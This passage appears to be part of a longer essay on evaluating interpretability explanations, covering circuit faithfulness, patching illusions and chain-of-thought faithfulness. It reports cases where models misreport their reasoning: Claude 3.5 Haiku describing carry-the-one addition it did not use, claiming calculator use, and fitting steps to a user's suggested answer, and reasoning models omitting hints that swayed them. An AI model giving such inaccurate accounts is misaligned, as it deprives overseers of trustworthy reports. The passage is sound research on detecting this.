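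The score *F* is often a difference between two logits, which are the numbers a model assigns to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. In the example, the full model's difference of 3.5 makes the right name, "Mary", e^3.5, or about 33, times as likely as "John". The circuit makes it about 18 times as likely, and the ablated model less than twice as likely. The circuit could therefore give the same answer as the full model every time, with less confidence, and still have a faithfulness of 0.8, so the score is not the percentage of answers that match.

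The average can also hide large errors. If the full model scores 3.5 on every sentence, a circuit that scores 4.9 on half of them and 0.9 on the other half averages 2.9. That gives the same faithfulness of 0.8, even though the circuit doesn't match the model on any sentence. Researchers should report the spread of the scores as well as the mean.

Faithfulness also applies only to the list of parts, not to what people say about them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define accuracy as the probability that an explanation gives to the observed data. Suppose one explanation assigns a probability of 90% to each of ten independent ablation results that then occur. Its accuracy is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. An explanation that assigned 50% to each would score about 0.001. By this measure, a list of attention heads with no description of what they do scores poorly even if the circuit is faithful, because it predicts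 so little. The measure is hard to apply in practice because few explanations of networks come with explicit probabilities.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

In the best-known example of these measurements, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, and its logit for that name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the other name.

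Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names, discards any that occur twice, and outputs the one that remains. They identified 26 attention heads that carry out these steps. Some heads detect that "John" is repeated. Others use this to steer attention away from "John", and the "name mover" heads copy the name they attend to. To check that the name movers copy names, the team calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

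On its own, the circuit had a logit difference 0.46 lower than the full model's, so it kept 87% of the full score. Unlike the formula above, this percentage doesn't subtract the ablated model's score. If that score were 0.5, the formula would give 0.85. The circuit includes only attention heads, and all the MLPs stayed in place during the tests. The model could no longer do the task when the team ablated every MLP after the first layer, so the explanation omits parts that the model needs.

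Wang and colleagues saw that faithfulness was not enough when they ablated all the name movers together and the score fell by only 5%, because backup heads had taken over. In a simpler case, a network might contain two separate circuits for a task and answer correctly if either works. A researcher who had found only one would measure perfect faithfulness despite missing the other.

They therefore added a test of completeness, which removes the same set of heads *K* from the circuit and from the full model and compares the results:

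incompleteness = |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

In the example with two parallel circuits, let *K* be the circuit the researcher found. When *K* is removed, the proposed explanation scores nothing but the network still succeeds through the other circuit, and the gap between their scores shows that the explanation omits a circuit. For GPT-2, the gap was small when *K* was a random set of heads or a whole class such as the name movers. But when the team searched for the set that produced the largest gap, the gap rose to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's original score. The sets that produced such large gaps mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not say what they had in common.

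Minimality, the opposite requirement, means that the circuit contains no unnecessary parts. A head passes if removing it substantially changes the score in at least one condition, such as when other heads have already been removed. For every head in the circuit, the change was at least 1% of the full model's score.

The team also built a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that work against the right name. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's differed by 0.46. But removing components at random showed that the simpler circuit was much less complete, so judging the two by faithfulness alone would have favored the worse explanation.

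Circuits found by automatic methods still need these checks. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports results for circuits that an algorithm found in GPT-2 for the same task, limited to 5% of the model's connections. The circuit found and tested on sentences that name the indirect object first had a faithfulness of −0.12, which means it did worse than the ablated model. The circuit for sentences that name the other person first reached only 0.12. Such results depend on the search method and on how many connections the circuit may keep, so a faithfulness score is not very informative without the circuit's size.

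### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Makelov and colleagues showed that when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole part, the patch can succeed even though the network doesn't use the patched state. They began with a tiny network that returns its input *x*. Its three internal units have the activations (*x*, 0, *x*), and the network computes its output by multiplying these by the weights 0, 2 and 1 and adding the results. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

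Suppose the input is 1, so the activations are (1, 0, 1), and a researcher patches in information from a run with the input 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first two units. The two runs differ along that direction because the first unit is 1 in this run and 5 in the other. Matching them adds 2 to each of the first two units, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. This is the predicted output, but the patch did not change the third unit, which is the one the network relies on. It produced the output by using the variation in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second unit.

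The same thing can happen in a real model. Makelov and colleagues used optimisation to search one MLP layer of GPT-2 for a direction that carries the information about which name comes first. Earlier analysis had given this layer no significant role in the task. Patching the direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, but patching the entire layer, which includes that direction, increased the preference by 8%. The layer has 3,072 activations and passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions cannot influence the output. Removing the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions shrank the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%.

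Patching a direction in the residual stream, between the heads that send the information and the heads that receive it, reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 140.7%. The model then usually favoured the wrong name. The reduction was still 127.5% after removing the part of the direction that could not reach the output. Activation patching can therefore identify a state that the network uses, provided that researchers also patch the whole component and remove whatever cannot reach the output.

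Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that which unit in the tiny network is working and which is dormant depends on the choice of coordinates, and that rotating the axes swaps them. The GPT-2 layer could also be described as containing two real signals that normally cancel out. The researchers think this is unlikely because their results suggest that such a direction exists in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts. In a real transformer, a rotation that made the direction look genuine would have to mix the activations of separate components, so the illusion is harder to attribute to the choice of coordinates.

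### Good scores from untrained networks

A test of what a network has learned should fail on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this check to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made several versions of each with random weights. They then trained autoencoders on the activations of every version and scored 100 features from each autoencoder.

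The scoring was automatic. A language model read examples of text that activated a feature and wrote a description of it. The model then used the description to judge whether marked words in new examples activated the feature. For Pythia-6.9b, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The scoring failed, as it should, on a control in which every occurrence of a word got a fresh random vector, so that no word had a consistent representation. In the smallest models, the trained version scored better than the random ones, but the gap narrowed as the models got bigger.

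This is probably because random networks preserve much of the structure in their input. If the same word always enters as the same vector, a random network will still turn it into a recognisable pattern, and an autoencoder can find a feature for it. The description "responds to this word" is then true of the feature, but it describes nothing that the network has learned. Heap and colleagues did find that features in later layers of trained networks respond to a wider range of words, while those in random networks mostly still respond to only one or a few. The result shows that a high average score for descriptions is poor evidence of accuracy unless a random network scores much lower, not that all features from trained networks are artefacts.

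Interchange interventions have a similar problem. They require a map from aspects of the network's activations to variables in the algorithm. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, which can only rotate and stretch the space of activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible map is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm perfectly.

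The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations, and that the right activations can produce any possible output. The first assumption means that a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's intermediate values itself, even if the network never computes them. After a swap, the map can convert the altered values into activations that produce the predicted output. The map is then carrying out the algorithm, and the network's own computation hardly matters.

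In experiments, such maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on the indirect-object task in language models with random weights. They also succeeded on the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task. Linear maps avoid this problem, but they miss anything a network stores non-linearly, and there is growing evidence that some networks do this. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be, but they found that the map needed for a perfect match becomes simpler as training progresses. Researchers could therefore compare trained and random networks at several levels of map complexity instead of relying on one score.

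The swap from Texas to California is less open to this objection, because Lindsey and colleagues had little opportunity to fit a map to the answer they wanted. They trained the dictionary that supplied the features without reference to the swap, and they grouped and labelled the features before measuring the swap's effects.

### What replacement models leave out

Explanations built from a dictionary of features inherit the dictionary's errors. A sparse autoencoder learns by minimising a quantity that *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives as

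‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*h*‖₁

where *x̂* is the reconstruction of the activation vector *x*, and *h* is the list of feature strengths. A larger λ puts more weight on keeping features inactive, which makes the reconstruction easier to read and less exact.

One way to judge the error is to insert the reconstruction into the network and measure how much worse the network predicts text. Researchers often compare this with the harm from setting the activations to zero. Suppose a model's prediction error (its loss) is 3.0 normally, 3.3 with the reconstruction and 8.0 with zeros. The reconstruction raises the loss by 0.3 and zeroing raises it by 5.0, so the reconstruction does 6% as much harm. However, zeroing an entire layer is an easy baseline to beat, and an increase from 3.0 to 3.3 could be much of the difference between a weaker model and a better one.

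The explanations of Claude 3.5 Haiku depend on a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a dictionary of features that reads the residual stream and imitates the outputs of the MLPs. The researchers put it in place of the MLPs to get a "replacement model" that is easier to read. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. The lowest error for a small 18-layer model was 11.5%. The small model's replacement chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases, on prompts from which the researchers had excluded the easiest tokens and those the original got wrong.

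To study a particular prompt, the researchers add the missing amounts back in as "error nodes" and keep the original model's attention patterns fixed. These changes guarantee that the adjusted replacement gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is no evidence of accuracy. The researchers then produce an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features influence each other and the answer. The graph shows what an error node affects, but no one can trace what caused it or what it means.

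Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much error nodes affect an explanation. Completeness here is the share of the influence on important nodes that comes from something other than error nodes. (It is unrelated to the test of the same name for the GPT-2 circuit.) The replacement score is stricter and gives credit for paths that run from the prompt to the answer through features alone. In one example graph from the 18-layer model, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. Replacing the cross-layer transcoder with a separate one for each layer hardly changed completeness, which was 0.78, but lowered the replacement score to 0.37. When a request for malicious code was written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

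Fixed attention patterns cause another kind of omission. Haiku answers "B" when asked which year the Second World War ended, with the options A (1776), B (1945) and C (1865). The graph shows that features on the correct option lead to this answer, but not how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that happens in the attention patterns.

The graphs are therefore hypotheses, which the researchers test by intervening on the original model. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. One layer after an intervention, the replacement and original models had changed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. These results support claims about broad steps, such as the one through Texas,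 more than claims about exact strengths or long chains.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are among these successes, and even their explanations cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic said the same in its summary for general readers, and added that some of the mechanisms might be artefacts of the tools. The estimate is an informal one of how often the method was useful to its inventors, and doesn't measure how faithful the explanations are or how much of Haiku people understand.

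Two benchmarks from 2025 are meant to make such evaluations comparable. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests methods for finding circuits and methods for locating the variables of an algorithm. SAEBench compares sparse autoencoders on a range of measures, including an automated interpretability score. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* defines this score as the share of text passages for which a language model, given a feature's description, correctly predicts whether the feature will be active. The result with random networks is a reason to distrust any such measure when it is used alone. Neither benchmark has settled how to evaluate explanations in general. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still lists evaluation and benchmarking among the open problems and proposes its own unified framework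 with five dimensions.

### Whether an accurate explanation may idealise

Taken literally, an explanation with a faithfulness of 0.8 is false, because the model doesn't produce its answers using only the circuit it describes. Philosophers of science disagree about whether a false explanation can still provide understanding.

Many successful scientific models are deliberately false in some respects. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules exerted no forces on each other. The law illustrates Elgin's point that an idealisation can help because it is false. Setting the forces to zero makes it obvious that they hardly matter under ordinary conditions. Angela Potochnik defends stronger distortions. Biologists explain why vampire bats share food with hungry neighbours by treating the bats as players in a repeated game, in an infinite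 population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction do affect how real bats evolve, but the model ignores them so that one causal pattern, the long-term benefit of returning favours, stands out.

Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa argue that the understanding we get from an idealised model comes from its true parts, while its false parts only make it more convenient. In their view, scientists can keep using the ideal gas law, but its falsehoods are not what make it illuminating.

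There has already been a similar argument about older tools for explaining AI. One tool, LIME, fits a simple linear equation to a classifier's behaviour near a particular input to show which features of the input mattered most. Boris Babic and colleagues object that such an equation works quite differently from the classifier and sometimes gives a different answer, so it gives people only a false impression of understanding. The usual reply is that the same objection would count against the ideal gas law. If the equation correctly identifies what made the difference, it can explain the decision even though the classifier never computes that equation.

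On Elgin's view, the circuit with a faithfulness of 0.8 could provide real understanding if an explanation can reasonably ignore the missing 0.2. For example, the missing part might come from two hundred other heads that each make the right name slightly more likely. Adding them would raise the score but might make the explanation worse, because the details would obscure the main pattern. Khalifa holds that people understand something better when they grasp more of what explains it, so he would consider the longer account an improvement, though a less convenient one. Someone with the shorter account would understand only what the circuit accurately describes. Both Elgin and Khalifa would reject an explanation based on the illusory direction in GPT-2, because it is wrong about the cause it is supposed to identify.

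A faithfulness of 0.8 doesn't show how a circuit's errors are distributed across sentences. Suppose one circuit recovers 80% of the effect on every sentence, while another recovers all of it on four sentences out of five and none on the fifth. Both have a faithfulness of 0.8 if the full model's score is the same for every sentence and so is the ablated model's. The first circuit could be a good idealisation that leaves out a steady background contribution. The second is wrong about a fifth of the cases, and nobody knows when to rely on it unless those cases can be identified.

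The comparison with physics is weakest at this point. Physicists choose their idealisations, know roughly when the ideal gas law fails, and can add terms for the missing forces. Interpretability researchers usually discover what their explanation leaves out only after building it, and they cannot yet say what the error nodes in an attribution graph contain. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) add in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* that when an explanation uses a simplified substitute, people can mistake concepts supplied by the explainer for the model's own. Researchers who defend a circuit as an idealisation should therefore identify what it omits, show by ablation that the omission makes little difference to the behaviour in question, and state the inputs on which this holds. The work on the indirect-object circuit partly meets this standard. The researchers identified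 what most of its heads do and restricted their claim to 15 templates, but they could not explain the sets of heads that produced a gap of 3.09.

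## How to test whether the model answers on relevant grounds

An explanation can be accurate even when the model it describes doesn't base its answers on relevant reasons, like the pupil who adds whenever he sees the word "more". Melanie Mitchell, interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), wants AI systems to reach "the right answer for the right reason" so that people can trust them, including in fields where results are hard to check.

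### Having a reason and using it

In *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, Ye imagines two students, Anna and Barry, who have both done exceptionally well in a course's papers and exams. Both believe they will get an A, Anna because of her results and Barry because he hopes it is true. Their evidence is equally strong, but Anna's belief seems better. Barry has a good reason for his belief, which may well be true, but he doesn't hold it for that reason.

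Barry lacks the basing relation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines as the relation between a belief and a reason for which the person holds it. Philosophers most often analyse it in terms of causes, and Anna's exam results cause her belief while Barry's don't cause his. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes some alternatives. On one, a belief is based on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief on losing the reason. On another, it depends on what the person would say to defend the belief. The second view seems too permissive, because Barry would probably mention his exam results if anyone challenged him.

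Something can cause a belief without being a reason for it. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, someone suddenly sees Sylvia, drops a cup of tea and scalds a leg. Seeing Sylvia helped cause the belief that the leg hurts, but it isn't evidence for that belief. Kevin McCain excludes such cases by counting only direct causes, meaning those that would still make a difference to the belief if everything else stayed fixed. Once the leg hurts, having seen Sylvia makes no further difference to the belief. McCain also requires that a person's reasons together be enough to sustain the belief without its other direct causes.

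Researchers can run such experiments on a network, though not on Barry, and may find either of two faults. The network may contain relevant information without using it, as Barry does, or it may use information that has no bearing on the right answer. For example, length doesn't make a multiple-choice option correct, but a model that always picks the longest one will score well if the test's writers tended to add detail to the correct options.

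### The procedure

A test for both faults has four steps:

1. List the grounds that would justify the answer, and some that would not.
2. Locate the internal states that carry each of them.
3. Write down what the answer should become if the model relies on a given ground, then intervene on the state that carries it.
4. Check that the answer changes as the relevant grounds dictate and does not change with the irrelevant ones.

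Suppose a model judges whether people can afford a loan. Its answer should depend on income and debts, not first names. If researchers replace the model's internal state representing an income of £40,000 with one representing £15,000, an approval should become a refusal. If they replace the state for "Anna" with one for "Barry", the answer should stay the same. If both replacements change the answer, the model is relying on irrelevant grounds as well as relevant ones.

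Inserting a feature into a model's computation shows whether the feature can change the answer, while removing it shows whether the answer depends on it. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) contrasts these two methods for comparing a model's written reasoning with the answer it gives when it writes none. Earlier researchers inserted features from the run with written reasoning into the run without it. The newer method ablates the concepts that the two runs share.

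Removal tests can miss a ground that has a backup, as happened with the attention heads in GPT-2. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares a belief with two sufficient reasons to a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the centre, which stays up if someone removes either the four or the one. The belief likewise rests on both reasons. Researchers therefore need to remove grounds together as well as singly, and check whether each can produce the answer without the other.

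### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer "Austin" passes most of this test. The relevant grounds are that Dallas is in Texas, that the prompt asks for a capital, and that Austin is the capital of Texas. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features that favour naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the features that favour naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. The model therefore uses Dallas to select the state and the request for a capital to select the kind of answer.

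The swap that produced "Sacramento" is stronger evidence, because damaging a network can cause all sorts of wrong answers but is unlikely to produce the capital of the state whose features the researchers inserted.

The direct path from Dallas to Austin complicates the result, because an association between two cities in the same state is a poorer ground for the answer than the two facts about Texas. The association would exist even if Austin were not the capital. When the researchers swapped the state features, the model answered "Sacramento" even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas, so the state features can outweigh the association, at least at the strengths they used. To test McCain's requirement that the reasons be sufficient, researchers could block the direct path and check whether the route through Texas alone still leads to "Austin".

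### What Claude does with 36 + 59

When Haiku adds 36 and 59, two pathways work in parallel. One estimates the size of the result. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 and promotes results ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

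The last-digit feature was also unexpectedly active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model correctly predicted the volume's year as 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the team replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which matches the replacement because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced how it computed the answer in this conversation too, and found the same parallel pathways. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process during training.

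The model's self-report is false, but its answer still rests on relevant grounds, because the last digits of two numbers determine the last digit of their sum and their approximate sizes determine its approximate size. (Whether a collection of such heuristics is orderly is a separate question.) Carrying the 1 is like Barry's exam results, a good justification that the model can state but did not use. An account on which basing depends on what a subject would say in its own defence would imply that the answer rests on carrying, so it is a poor guide to language models.

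The reason a model gives can also be factually wrong. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, a language model tried to make programs run faster and explained each change. Its changes helped in 72% of cases, but its explanations matched the measured effects in only 41%. It proposed to speed up one program by reducing how often the processor failed to find data in its fast memory. The program ran slightly faster, but the number of these failures stayed flat. The behaviour alone doesn't show whether the model acted on a mistaken view of the processor or on something it never mentioned.

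### Whether written reasoning reflects the grounds

Many models write out a chain of thought, a text that works towards the answer step by step. Reading it is not enough to find a model's grounds, because the model may not have used the steps it wrote. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku uses its written steps in some cases but not in others. When asked for the square root of 0.64, Haiku used the square root of 64, as it wrote, and it kept to the right result when the user suggested a wrong one. When asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute directly, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, but the researchers found no sign of a calculation. In another version of the cosine problem, the user said that the final answer, five times the cosine, was 4. Haiku divided 4 by 5 internally and reported 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers varied the suggested answer, the written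 steps changed to fit it.

Larger experiments measure whether models mention what influenced their answers, and whether the steps they write influence those answers. To measure the first, researchers add a hint to a question and, when it changes the answer, check whether the model mentions it. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, mention such hints significantly more often than other models do. But the rate varies widely among them. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 reasoning models with public weights on 498 multiple-choice questions, using six kinds of hint. The share of influenced answers in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this share better than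 model size did.

A keyword search found acknowledgements of the influence in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to suggest that models recognise the influence but suppress mention of it in their answers. The gap may also be partly due to length, since final answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning before them.

Such percentages depend on the classifier used to identify acknowledgements. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared automatic classifiers on the same chains of thought. A pipeline that combined text patterns with a panel of language models ranked Qwen3.5-27B first of the 12 models, while a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, ranked it seventh. For hints that appeal to a user's opinion, the pipeline accepted 883 acknowledgements that the single judge rejected, while the judge accepted only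 two that the pipeline rejected. It is therefore unsafe to compare figures from studies that use different classifiers.

A model can mention every influence and still pad its reasoning with steps it doesn't use. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the effect of single steps by slightly changing the numbers in them. Their score is

*T* = ½(|*N*| + |*S*|)

where *N* is the drop in the model's confidence in its original answer when they change the step and leave the earlier steps intact, and *S* is the drop when they have changed the earlier steps as well. Suppose changing a step lowers the confidence from 0.98 to 0.97 in the first condition and from 0.60 to 0.20 in the second. Then *T* = ½(0.01 + 0.40) = 0.205. The model hardly needs this step while the earlier ones are intact, but the step can support the answer when they fail, like the fifth leg of the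 table. A test of *N* alone would have missed it.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if *T* is 0.005 or less. On a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps in Qwen3.6-35B's reasoning were decorative, compared with about 35% for the much larger Kimi-K2.6. The model they tested kept most of its accuracy when they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps. Even steps where a model appears to check its own work can be decorative. In one example, the check was correct but the model still gave a wrong answer.

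How much a model relies on its written reasoning also depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict two large models' final answers from their activations. On easy questions that mostly require recall, the probes could predict the answer far earlier than a monitor that read the text. Stopping the reasoning once a probe was confident cut up to 80% of the text on these questions and up to 30% on difficult science questions, with similar accuracy. The early stopping shows that the model didn't need the rest of the text to reach its answer, whereas the probes alone show only that the answer was present.

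In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) ran the experiment closest to the four-step procedure. They gave small models lists of facts about invented names and asked questions that took two to six steps to answer. They then changed one fact so that one step of the written reasoning named something else, and copied the activations at that step into a run with the original facts. If the model relied on that step, its answer should change to a specific one they had worked out beforehand.

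Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases. Inserting the same activations at a random place in the text produced that answer in only 11.3%. Changing the activations at the original fact in the prompt produced it in 83%, roughly the most the method could be expected to achieve. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its written steps, and its rate of predicted answers fell from 68.4% on two-step questions to 29.7% on six-step ones.

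Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also tried the usual method of editing the written step itself, and Qwen3-4B then gave the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases. They conclude that results from edited text overstate how much a model relies on its steps, and advise treating such results as upper bounds. Their evidence covers only simple lookups and one family of models, and an experiment on addition is evidence against their conclusion.

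### When the test changes the mechanism

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, add three-digit numbers in written steps. To test a step such as "511 + 30 = 541", they changed 511 to 611 and checked whether the model now wrote 641. Averaged over five steps, the model wrote the predicted number only 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the finished sum, it copied the altered version about half the time and otherwise gave the original.

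These results suggest that the written steps have little effect on the model's answer, but Kang and colleagues suspected that their edits had changed the model's behaviour. When they let the model continue after an edit, it usually corrected the error. In some cases it worked around the error in an odd way. For 252 + 175, the edited step began by adding 500 instead of 100, and the model then subtracted 325 to reach the correct sum of 427.

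To find out what the model does without interference, the researchers recorded its attention patterns on other, unedited problems and forced it to use those patterns while it read an edited step. For one of the steps, the model then wrote the predicted number 73.3% of the time, up from 21.1%. Patterns recorded from edited problems gave only 14.7%, so freezing attention did not in itself cause the increase. The model apparently relies on this step in ordinary runs but relies on it less when the step looks wrong. Tests that edit the text can therefore understate a model's reliance on its reasoning as well as overstate it, so their results are not a safe upper bound on that reliance.

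The result also depends on the layer. Changing the activations in layers 5 to 19 usually produced the predicted number, while changing earlier or later layers mostly left the original result. Kang and colleagues think the early layers detect the error in time for the model to adjust. A researcher who had tried only an early layer would have concluded that the model does not use its own reasoning. The choice of layer mattered less at most of the other steps, so it does not explain every failed prediction.

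The alternative route in GPT-OSS-20B does nothing until an edit activates it, which raises the philosophical question of whether it is a ground of the model's answers before the edit. Keith Lehrer imagined a superstitious lawyer who believes a client is innocent because of a card reading. The lawyer then finds a sound argument for the client's innocence, but strong emotions about the case stop the argument from affecting the belief. Marshall Swain holds that the belief also rests on the argument if the argument would have caused it without the card reading. Alvin Goldman replies that a belief fixed solely by the card reading is not justified. On Swain's view, the alternative route may be among the grounds of the model's answers even before the edit. Reason-basing concerns the grounds the model in fact used, which favours Goldman's side, but anyone who wants to predict the model's answers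 needs to know about both routes.

Most of the larger experiments on written reasoning used models with public weights, many of them small. An essay in Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not release the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests on them. In the same essay, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that a well-known negative result about AI reasoning came from a training quirk in now-obsolete models. That result concerned accuracy on puzzles, not whether models use the reasoning they write, but the warning against generalising from older models also applies here.

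### Neurons as reasons for and against

Hornischer and Leitgeb start from the model's neurons, whereas the experiments on chains of thought start from grounds the model has written out. They calculate how strongly each neuron counts for or against any proposition a researcher specifies. They first choose a set of situations, such as 1,024 images of handwritten digits with their labels. A neuron's reasons vector is the list of its activations, one for each situation. A proposition, such as "the image shows a 3", is the set of situations in which it is true.

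The method treats the vector as evidence that shifts probabilities. If *b*(*w*) is the probability of situation *w* beforehand and *x*(*w*) is the neuron's activation in it, the new probability of a proposition *A* is

*b*′(*A*) = Σ e^*x*(*w*) *b*(*w*), summed over the situations in *A*, divided by the same sum over all situations

The strength with which the neuron speaks for *A* is half the logarithm of the factor by which the odds of *A* have changed:

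*D* = ½ log( [*b*′(*A*) / *b*′(not *A*)] / [*b*(*A*) / *b*(not *A*)] )

Suppose there are four equally likely images, two of a 3 and two of an 8, and a neuron has activations of 2 and 1 on the 3s and 0 on both 8s. Weighting each image by the exponential of its activation raises the odds of a 3 from 1 to (e² + e¹)/(e⁰ + e⁰), or about 5.05. The neuron is therefore evidence for "3" with a strength of ½ log 5.05, or about 0.81, and evidence against "8" with the same strength.

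For a group of neurons, the method adds the vectors. Suppose a second neuron has the activations 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the same four images. Alone, it leaves the odds at 1, so its strength is zero. The sum of the two vectors is 2, 2, 1, 0, which gives a strength of only about 0.69. Strengths therefore don't add up, and a neuron that is neutral by itself can lower a group's strength for a proposition. Since one vector yields a strength for every proposition, the method also works for neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

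Hornischer and Leitgeb tested these readings by intervention. In a small image network, they took the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against the digit shown and pushed their activations in the opposite direction. The network then always gave a different digit, except for some images of a 1. They also tried to make the network choose a particular other digit by pushing the neurons that counted in favor of it. This worked in about 60% of cases for seven of the ten digits. In the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, they intervened on ten positions in the last layer while the model classified film reviews. This turned 97.9% of its correct "positive" classifications into "negative" ones and 98.6% of its correct "negative" classifications into "positive" ones.

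The strengths are computed from activations alone, so they show what a neuron's activity correlates with, not whether the network uses it. Makelov and colleagues built a tiny network with activations (*x*, 0, *x*), in which the first unit is disconnected and the third is working. These two units have identical reasons vectors and therefore identical strengths, so only the interventions can distinguish them.

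The strengths also cannot separate a relevant ground from an accidental one. If every 3 in the sample happened to be in blue ink, a neuron that responded to blue would count in favour of "3". A neuron near the output may also encode the answer rather than the grounds for it. One would expect the last layer of a language model to contain a state close to "say positive", and reversing that state will reverse the answer whatever the model based it on. To find the grounds, researchers would have to state propositions about them, such as "the review calls the jokes laboured", and intervene on earlier layers. Hornischer and Leitgeb call for tests on bigger models and harder tasks.

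### Causes and reasons

Someone may object that it is a mistake to talk about a network's grounds, because its activations follow from its inputs and weights by arithmetic, so it has causes but no reasons. *Epistemic Reasons II* illustrates the distinction with Jessie, whose brain lesion makes groundless beliefs pop into her head. The lesion is a reason why she has these beliefs, but she has no reasons of her own for them. According to the objection, every state in a network is like the lesion, so the Texas features explain why the model says "Austin" but are not the model's reason for saying it.

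The distinction is sound, but it doesn't rule out a cause being a reason. Anna's beliefs have causes in her brain, and on the most common account of basing, her exam results are her reason for her belief partly because they cause it. The objector needs to say what separates such causes from lesions.

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states, not by what it is made of. They can apply the same idea to reasons. A state is a ground for an answer if it carries information that supports the answer and affects the answer in a way that follows that support. Jessie's lesion meets neither condition. It carries no information about the subject of her beliefs, and changing the lesion would not change her beliefs to match. The Texas features meet both, since replacing them with those of another U.S. state makes the model answer with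 that state's capital.

John Turri's version of the causal theory supports this reply. It requires that when a reason causes a belief, the causation manifest one of the person's cognitive traits, such as a habit of making a certain kind of inference. Seeing Sylvia causes the belief about the leg by accident, not through such a habit. Swaps that work for several places suggest that a network has a habit of this kind, though a single swap would be weak evidence.

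Other accounts set conditions that these experiments do not test. Ye requires the person to believe that the reason supports the conclusion, and this belief must explain why the reason has its effect. To meet this condition, a model would need a state that represents how Texas bears on the answer, as well as the state that represents Texas. Models also may not have beliefs at all. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that not every state that represents the world is a belief, and that beliefs have their own standards of correctness. If only beliefs can have a basis in the philosophers' sense, the answers of a network without beliefs have no such basis.

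The functionalist can concede this and still distinguish answers that vary with the facts that would justify them from answers that vary with a user's suggestion or the length of an option. This distinction matters for the test, and it holds whether or not the states involved count as beliefs.

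## How to test whether the explanation holds under changed conditions

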